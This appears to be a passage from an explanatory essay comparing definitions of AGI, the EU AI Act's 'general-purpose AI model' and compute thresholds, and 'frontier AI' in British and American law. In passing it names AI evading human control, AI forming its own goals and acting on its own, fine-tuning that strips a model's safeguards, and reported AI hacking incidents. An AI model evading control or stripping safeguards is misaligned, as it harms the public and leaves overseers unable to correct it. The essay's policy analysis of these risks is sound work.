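The definition also has some of the faults that the paper finds in others. The paper rejects the definition in OpenAI's charter partly because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is just as open-ended. Considering speed of learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide whether a system that learns 50 tasks in an hour each is more adaptable than one that learns 500 in a day each. The paper deliberately leaves open which tasks have "utility", and it sets no speed at which a system would qualify.

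### The four test systems

| System | $1 million test | Drop-in remote worker | Research intern | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No known success | Not for most jobs | Probably, by OpenAI's definition | No |
| Imagined system that can do any computer job | Uncertain | Yes, if the price is right | Yes | No |

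AlphaFold 2 fails even the test written by people who admire it, because it can't adapt to anything outside its speciality. They want something closer to a system that could produce a new AlphaFold for each new problem. The imagined system also fails their test, because it only has to match a competent professional and can't learn physical work.

A narrow system could pass some of these tests. A program that could only run online shops might make the $1 million, and one that knew only machine learning might become an automated researcher. This hardly matters for predicting a phase change, because an intelligence explosion would be no safer if the system behind it lacked unrelated skills. But passing one of these tests doesn't show that a system is good at anything else, and that is much of what people want to know when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

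### A name for the dangerous kind

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe want a term that names a kind of AI rather than a job it can do. In one online debate, the person who raised the subject complained that "AGI" now covers both near-future language models and something much more dangerous. The dangerous kind would go on learning after its training, form its own beliefs and goals, understand its situation and act on its own. A bomb is dangerous because somebody might set it off, but this kind of AI would be dangerous in the way a tiger is, because it would have aims and could work out how to achieve them. The argument is that using one term for both kinds makes people who fear the second sound paranoid about a tool.

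The suggestions included "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI", "artificial open learning agent" and "long horizon AI". The person who asked objected to most of the early ones. "Sentient AI" suggests feeling more than understanding, and "artificial individuals" shortens to "AI". The eventual favourite was "superhuman entities".

One participant thought it would be more useful to list the features a system has, such as its own goals or the ability to retrain itself or work without supervision. That would avoid arguments over the name, and two systems with different dangers would get different descriptions. The reply was that spelling everything out in every discussion defeats the purpose of having a shared term.

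## What is a general-purpose AI model in EU law?

A law needs a single term so that companies know whether it applies to them. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model", which means any model that does many different things reasonably well, although the phrase sounds much like "artificial general intelligence". In practice, the main test is how much computation went into training the model.

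### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the proposal's three risk groups as unacceptable, high and limited. A system's group depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a spam filter is not. This approach suits narrow AI, which usually has a specific purpose.

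GPT-4 can rank job applicants and filter spam, but OpenAI did not design it specifically for either. A law based only on intended purpose would have either left out such a model or put it in several risk groups at once. Regulating only the companies that choose a use would also have been inadequate, because a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 can't see how OpenAI trained the model. The firm therefore can't easily find out why its tool treats some applicants unfairly. The Commission gives this dependence as a reason for placing duties on the companies that make the models.

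### From "system" to "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed on its version of the law on December 6, 2022. It used the term "general purpose AI system" for a system that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. "General" mostly meant useful in many settings. A program that only transcribed speech could have qualified, because hospitals, courts and call centres all need transcription.

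ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to influence that text. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version, borrowing Stanford's term "foundation model". Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. It kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate term for systems that people could use in ways their makers had not specifically planned.

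Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise that December imposed modest duties on the makers of all such models and heavier ones on the makers of the most capable. It also combined "general-purpose" from the Council with "model" from Parliament. The final definition depends on what a model can do, not on the provider's intention or the method of training.

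### The definition, condition by condition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of a variety of downstream systems, meaning products built on the model.

The Act doesn't define "significant generality". The closest it comes to a measure is in a recital, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself. A language model, for example, predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word. Article 3(63) mentions this method only as an example, so a model trained in another way can still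 qualify. *General-purpose AI models*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with one that identifies faulty components on a production line.

"Competently" is the only word in the definition that concerns level of performance. It sets a minimum, but the Act doesn't specify whether that minimum is human ability or some other level. The Act also doesn't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct. Translating into French and into German could count as two tasks or one. The same gaps weakened Google DeepMind's levels of AGI.

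Integration into downstream systems is the easiest condition to meet, since programmers can connect almost any model to other software. A model meets it if it could go into many products, even if it is only in one. The category exists because a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, and this condition reflects that risk.

The definition applies however a company supplies the model, whether as a download or through an online service. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a laboratory used only for its own research would probably still fall outside the definition, however capable it was. Definitions of AGI have no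 such exception, because releasing a system does not change how intelligent it is.

### Models and systems

A model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that has run on GPT-4 and other models. The Act has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT fits that definition, but a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 does not, because it serves one purpose even though its underlying model is general-purpose.

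This lets the Act divide responsibility between OpenAI, as the provider of the model, and the recruitment firm, as the provider of a high-risk system. The older rules about intended purpose apply to the firm because it has chosen a purpose, while OpenAI, which has not, is covered by the newer rules. The drawback is that the definition in Article 3(63) covers only the model, and some abilities belong to the whole system. For example, an agent that can browse the web and run programs is more capable than the model inside it.

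### The 10²³ test

Companies can't easily tell from Article 3(63) whether they have made a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

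The Commission chose compute because it considered a precise list of tasks unworkable and wanted a test that small companies could apply cheaply. An earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, came from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The draft described benchmarks as "too immature" for the purpose. Both it and the guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

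The Commission's April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. In both the draft and the final version, the Commission based the threshold on the compute that developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters. The draft's examples included several models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research. The Commission removed these as unrepresentative and raised the threshold tenfold.

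In the remaining eight examples, training compute is only loosely related to model size. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another, with only 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developers trained it on eleven times as much text. By compute alone, only the smaller model counts as a general-purpose model, even though it has fewer than the billion parameters that the recital mentions.

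The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet its criterion but are not general-purpose and for models that are general-purpose but do not meet it. Most of its hypothetical examples are models trained with a lot of compute that can do only one kind of task.

| Imaginary model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
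| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it generates text | No |
| Model that only composes songs from prompts | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it generates sung words | No |
| Model that only plays chess | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |

The Council's 2022 definition could have covered a transcription model, which is now a standard example of a model outside the legal definition. A model below the training-compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually general.

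Models that write only computer code are especially hard to classify as narrow or general, because nearly any task done at a computer can be described as a programming task. The AI Office's draft guidelines suggested that these models might not count as general-purpose because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a form of text.

### A worked example

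The guidelines use the same approximation for language models as the one given earlier for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and 63% of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". With the same number of parameters, the model would pass the higher threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

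A company can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the peak operations each can do per second and the fraction of that peak they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, an Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves half of that. A thousand of these chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in a little over two days but need almost eight months to reach 10²⁵. A fairly small company can therefore make a general-purpose model, but reaching the higher threshold takes far more money.

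Many companies modify someone else's model instead of training their own. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Adapting it to legal work with a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold for now.

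If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model would then reach the limit after 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

The one-third rule is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, because a little well-chosen training can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill, and a large amount of repetitive data may change little. But the rule keeps thousands of firms that make minor adjustments from having to document a model they didn't build.

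### Systemic risk and the return of level

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their models for regulators and for the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

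The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Membership in the lower tier depends mainly on how broad a model's abilities are. The upper tier also depends on how capable the model is compared with other models, whereas AGI and superintelligence are defined by comparison with people. A model could be worse than a competent professional at most jobs and still belong in the upper tier because no other model was better.

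The Commission has stated that it expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to change as models improve. But the Act sets a fixed threshold, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold, and they can hardly all have been among the most advanced. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

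A provider can challenge the presumption by showing, for example, that its model scores well below the leading ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the upper tier by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers safeguards a way of managing the risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. Two models with the same abilities therefore belong in the same tier even if one has much better protections.

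The Commission can also add models below 10²⁵ FLOP to the upper tier. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A model can therefore enter the upper tier partly because it is popular, although popularity measures neither the breadth nor the level of its abilities.

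The definition can also be hard to apply to models with jagged abilities, such as one that is the best in the world at mathematics but well behind at programming. It doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in most fields or only one. Requiring only one would fit the Act's focus on risk, because a model that is excellent at cyberattacks can do great harm even if it is weak at other tasks.

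### Is compute a good proxy?

One objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She pointed out that many smaller models outperform larger, older ones.

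The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its training compute, counting only those 37 billion, was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold for systemic risk. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. One of the strongest models in the world therefore seems to have been below the threshold.

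For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the compute estimate depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The AI Office's draft specified the parameters active at each step. The final guidelines limit the simple formula to dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token.

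Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The smaller model's training compute includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developers then discard, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Failed experiments don't count either, although researchers learn from them. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, although recent models often perform better when they have longer to reason.

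Defenders of the thresholds accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is useful as an initial filter for finding models that deserve closer attention, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. Compute is relatively easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's ability. Companies also know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when the model can't yet be benchmarked, so they can notify a regulator in advance.

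Heim and Koessler make a convincing case for compute as a first test. The Act mostly uses it that way, since providers can contest a classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. However, crossing the threshold triggers duties immediately, which goes further than Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute is least reliable for small, efficient models with dangerous abilities, and the law depends on the Commission to notice them.

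Applying the thresholds also depends on providers estimating their own compute honestly and correctly. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the upper threshold. An open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, called for the EU to build the capacity to check such claims itself.

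### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 3(63). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of which alters the 10²⁵ threshold.

The amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2026. Legislators added the model rules because regulating systems by intended purpose was not enough, and these rules are now in force well before much of the law that relies on intended purpose. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into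 force*, the amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing systems whose provider developed the general-purpose model inside them.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It expected providers to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose and whether they carried systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk.

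### "General-purpose AI" outside the law

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also uses "general-purpose AI". Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The first full edition, published in January 2025, applies the term to AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model still counts after someone adapts it mainly for a narrower set of tasks. The report doesn't need a compute threshold because its definition only sets the scope of the review and doesn't determine which companies can be fined.

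An interim version from May 2024 warned against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, which it presented as a more demanding concept. "General-purpose" describes how many uses something has. A kitchen knife, for example, is general-purpose even if a specialised tool does each of its jobs better. "General intelligence", by contrast, usually implies a comparison with a human mind.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model. The Act would probably count it as general-purpose, although people at OpenAI were reluctant to call it AGI. Because the term "general-purpose AI model" requires very little of a system, it is a fairly good name for the broad but middling systems that had no place in the three-way scheme.

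### The four test systems

| System | General-purpose AI model? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Presumed, but OpenAI could contest it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Imagined system that can do any computer job | Yes, if a single model on the market does the work | Probably, if it appeared today |

AlphaFold 2 was trained with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and generates neither language nor images, so it fails both parts of the indicative test. More compute would not change this, since the Commission's examples of excluded models include weather models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which do only one kind of task. AlphaFold's superhuman level of performance is also irrelevant, because only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk.

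GPT-4 easily qualifies as general-purpose. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the upper threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. That was plainly right in 2023. By late 2026 GPT-4 was far behind the best models, and OpenAI would have a strong argument that it no longer had high-impact capabilities. A model could therefore leave the upper tier without changing, because others had improved.

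GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute is unknown, but this hardly affects its classification. The model is among the most advanced available, which is enough to place it in the upper tier even without the presumption based on compute. Its abilities are jagged, but it is still general-purpose because the Act requires competence at a wide range of tasks, not all of them.

The imagined system can do any job done at a computer, so it is as broad as the definition could require. If one model did all the work, it would be general-purpose once its owner put it on the market, and its abilities would probably match or exceed those of today's best models. But the system might instead be a collection of several thousand narrow models, like the services Drexler described. Each model would do one job, so none would display "significant generality". The collection might not count as a general-purpose AI system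 either, because the Act requires such a system to be based on a general-purpose model. The most broadly capable of the four systems could therefore fall outside the EU's general-purpose categories, although the rules for high-risk uses would still apply to parts of it.

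## What does "frontier AI" pick out?

Britain and several American states use "frontier AI" or "frontier model" for roughly the models that the EU's AI Act puts in its upper tier. The word "frontier" suggests that a model counts only while it is close to the best. People also use it for models that might be dangerous, and American legislators use it for broad models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. These uses often cover different models. GPT-4 was among the best models of 2023, but it may never have been dangerous enough to count under the second use, and it was trained with too little compute to count under the American laws.

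### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than its current meaning, although critics have credited OpenAI with coining it. For Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich searched for the phrase in Nexis, a news database, and Scopus, a database of journal articles. The first clear uses she found dated from around 2018, and quite a few were in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for example, China Daily reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest journal articles she found, both from 2019, were also by Chinese researchers. One was about medicine. The other, about finance, counted expert systems as frontier technology, although such systems were already popular in the 1980s.

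"Frontier" in these sources meant little more than "cutting-edge". The Oxford English Dictionary illustrates that sense with a sentence from 1955 about guided missiles. Nerlich found that the early uses were neutral or positive, with no special emphasis on catastrophe.

The word "frontier" took on a warning tone in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models that might threaten public safety. Twenty days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe development. The forum's definition covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, taken literally, excludes every existing model.

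The British government soon adopted the word too. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Its explanation of the new name closely followed a blog post by three of the July paper's authors.

### Dangerous or merely advanced

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples of such capabilities are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

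The definition uses the word "could" because many of the proposed precautions, such as risk assessments, have to happen before anyone knows what a model can do. As a first step, the paper suggests using training compute to identify models that advance the state of the art. But being state-of-the-art is only a sign that a model may belong in the category. Once regulators have learned which training runs tend to produce dangerous abilities, the category could also include models that are no longer among the best.

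This definition is fixed, because its threshold for danger doesn't rise when a rival releases a better model. A model can still leave the category if careful testing shows that it lacks the dangerous abilities, but that change comes from new information about the model itself.

Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from "frontier AI", even dangerous ones. They cite a drug-discovery system that generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for toxic ones. People who build such a tool intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so a law aimed at that specific use may work better. A broad model's abilities, by contrast, may surprise its own developers. A foundation model adapted to a single dangerous speciality still counts as frontier AI.

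"Frontier AI Regulation" describes its definition of the term as too imprecise for regulation. It also avoids the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers don't confuse its category with the broader one in the EU's draft law.

In October 2023 the British government published a different definition for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models". This definition is relative and does not require a model to be dangerous. The paper gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples.

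The discussion paper left out AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 because they could do fewer kinds of tasks. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at the summit, was less strict and also covered specific narrow systems with harmful capabilities that matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models.

GPT-4 easily met the Bletchley definition in November 2023, when it was arguably the best model available. By late 2026 it no longer qualified, although it had not changed, because it was far behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the July definition, GPT-4 was a doubtful case from the start. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that the next generation might. Better models have not changed GPT-4's status under this definition, because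 they don't make GPT-4 itself more or less dangerous.

The word "today's" makes the Bletchley definition ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the standard stays at about the level of GPT-4, and many cheap models of 2026 count as frontier AI. If it means the time when somebody applies the definition, only a few do. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better. It is also unclear how close a model has to be to the leaders to "match" them. Bard was generally weaker than GPT-4, so its inclusion suggests that the British government allowed some gap.

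### From a word to a number

A company has to know whether a law applies to its model, and it can't reliably work that out from either definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, compares several attempts to write a usable test.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation model". Its general definition resembled the one in the July paper. A model had to be broadly applicable, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and either be very good at seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify to become so. It counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

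The order also set an interim test for which models companies had to report until the Department of Commerce wrote a detailed rule. The test covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The most capable models at the time had taken 5 × 10²⁵ or fewer, so this threshold applied only to future models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. The test could therefore cover a fairly small, narrow system if its field was worrying enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

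California's first attempt, SB 1047, went through two different definitions in 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. This second criterion was meant to cover equally capable models if developers later needed less compute to build them.

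The British government's paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for language models each year. If that continued, developers could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 5 × 10²⁵ in 2025, 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would then be covered in 2027. GPT-4 itself would not, which makes sense because the new model would be much more capable.

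After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance route with a minimum cost. The final version covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of compute then halved, a developer would have to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied. The effective threshold would therefore have risen over time, whereas it would have fallen under the May version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

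A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has a simpler test. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines a foundation model in much the same way as the European Parliament's 2023 draft. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

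Danger is no longer part of the definition. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" separately, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must explain how they assess and manage that risk. A frontier model can therefore be harmless, and its developer can report that it is.

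New York's original test was more complicated. Under the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a frontier model had to use both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute. The act also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026)). In March 2026 New York dropped the cost requirement and the distillation rule and adopted California's wording almost exactly (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amended definitions take effect in January 2027 (New York State Senate's *Section 1420*). Illinois passed SB 315, which has the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

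| Measure | What it covers | Does it cover GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general definition (revoked) | Broad, large models that are, or could easily become, very good at seriously dangerous tasks | Debatable |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶ operations, or enough to match a 2024 model above that line | Almost certainly not |
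| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or a costly modification of such a model | No |
| RAISE Act, original version | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million | No |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | No |

GPT-4 was one of the main examples of frontier AI at the Bletchley summit and is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law, but it would not have counted as a frontier model under California's law. Its estimated training compute is only a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so even a large error in the estimate would not change that result.

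### A secret test

The federal government has since adopted a test with no compute threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified measure of AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

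Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some of these partners may run critical infrastructure, and early access would help them find and fix weaknesses. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The order as written doesn't require breadth, so it could cover a program that was extremely good at breaking into computers and useless at everything else. California's law would exclude such a program. GPT-4 is very unlikely to qualify under the order because its cyber abilities are far behind those of current models, but nobody outside the government can check the threshold.

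The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If Conner is right, a company could in practice need approval under an unpublished definition.

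### Too many models or too few

These definitions go wrong in different ways. Training compute stands in for ability, which stands in for risk. The Institute for Law and AI warns that a legal definition with several such layers can easily drift from its original purpose. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover too few models if developers learn to produce dangerous abilities with less compute, and too many if 10²⁶ becomes an ordinary amount and most models above it are far from the frontier.

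The second mistake has a precedent. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by how many operations they could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

A direct test of ability avoids the drift but usually can't be run until after training. A direct test of risk would in principle be better still, because it could exempt a capable model that was shown to be safe, but risk is even harder to measure than ability. Although the federal cyber test has these difficulties, it measures something close to the actual danger.

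The institute also discusses defining "frontier AI" by how well regulators understand a model. In a somewhat similar way, American chemical law treats a substance as new, and requires extra steps from its manufacturer, if the substance is not on an official list of known chemicals. Under this definition, a model would stop being "frontier" once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. GPT-4 would probably have left the category by now, even if no better model had appeared, because people have studied it for more than three years. But familiarity can be misleading. The British government's paper notes that users often discover abilities that tests before release missed.

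By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, so that they still apply to models and companies at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour keeping a compute threshold. A new figure would take effect only if the legislature adopted it.

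SB 53 may also have a gap when two companies contribute compute to the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and another improves it with 4 × 10²⁵ more. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has. On a literal reading, nobody would have a frontier developer's duties for this model. A court might read the law differently, and few companies use that much compute on somebody else's model.

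Mistakes at the boundary are less serious than they might seem because the state laws mostly require companies to publish information. When New York amended the RAISE Act, it removed a requirement for independent audits and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reporting is an inconvenience for a company that the law covers unnecessarily, but wrongly excluding a dangerous model could matter much more.

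### Who chose the word?

Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation who took part in the Bletchley summit, accused the British government of letting industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the first proper definition he could find came from the July paper, which was written mostly by people outside OpenAI.

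Stilgoe was wrong about the origin, but the companies did help shape the term. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and another four listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Still, the paper argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments might need to license the most dangerous models. Licensing can sometimes benefit large companies because small rivals find it harder to afford, but it would be an odd proposal from an industry that only wanted to avoid regulation.

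Stilgoe's concern about priorities is harder to dismiss. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Nerlich quotes, listed systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that were inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and disabled people. Most such systems are narrow, so a summit about frontier AI would pay less attention to them. Anderljung and colleagues say their rules would complement urgent work on existing harms, and the British government's paper discusses bias and job losses. But a summit's name still affects how officials spend their limited time.

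The claim that the risks are imaginary now looks wrong, at least for cyberattacks. By September 2026, CBS News had carried a report that Anthropic had disclosed another AI hacking incident, the fourth of its kind.

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to the metaphor itself. They argue that Americans have long used the idea of a frontier as a "permission structure" for taking what belongs to others. During the California gold rush, miners trespassed on public land and were allowed to claim the minerals they found there. Schneier and Sanders compare this to AI companies that train models on copyrighted work and hope that the law can't keep up. They also mention Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour reviewing violent and abusive material for OpenAI.

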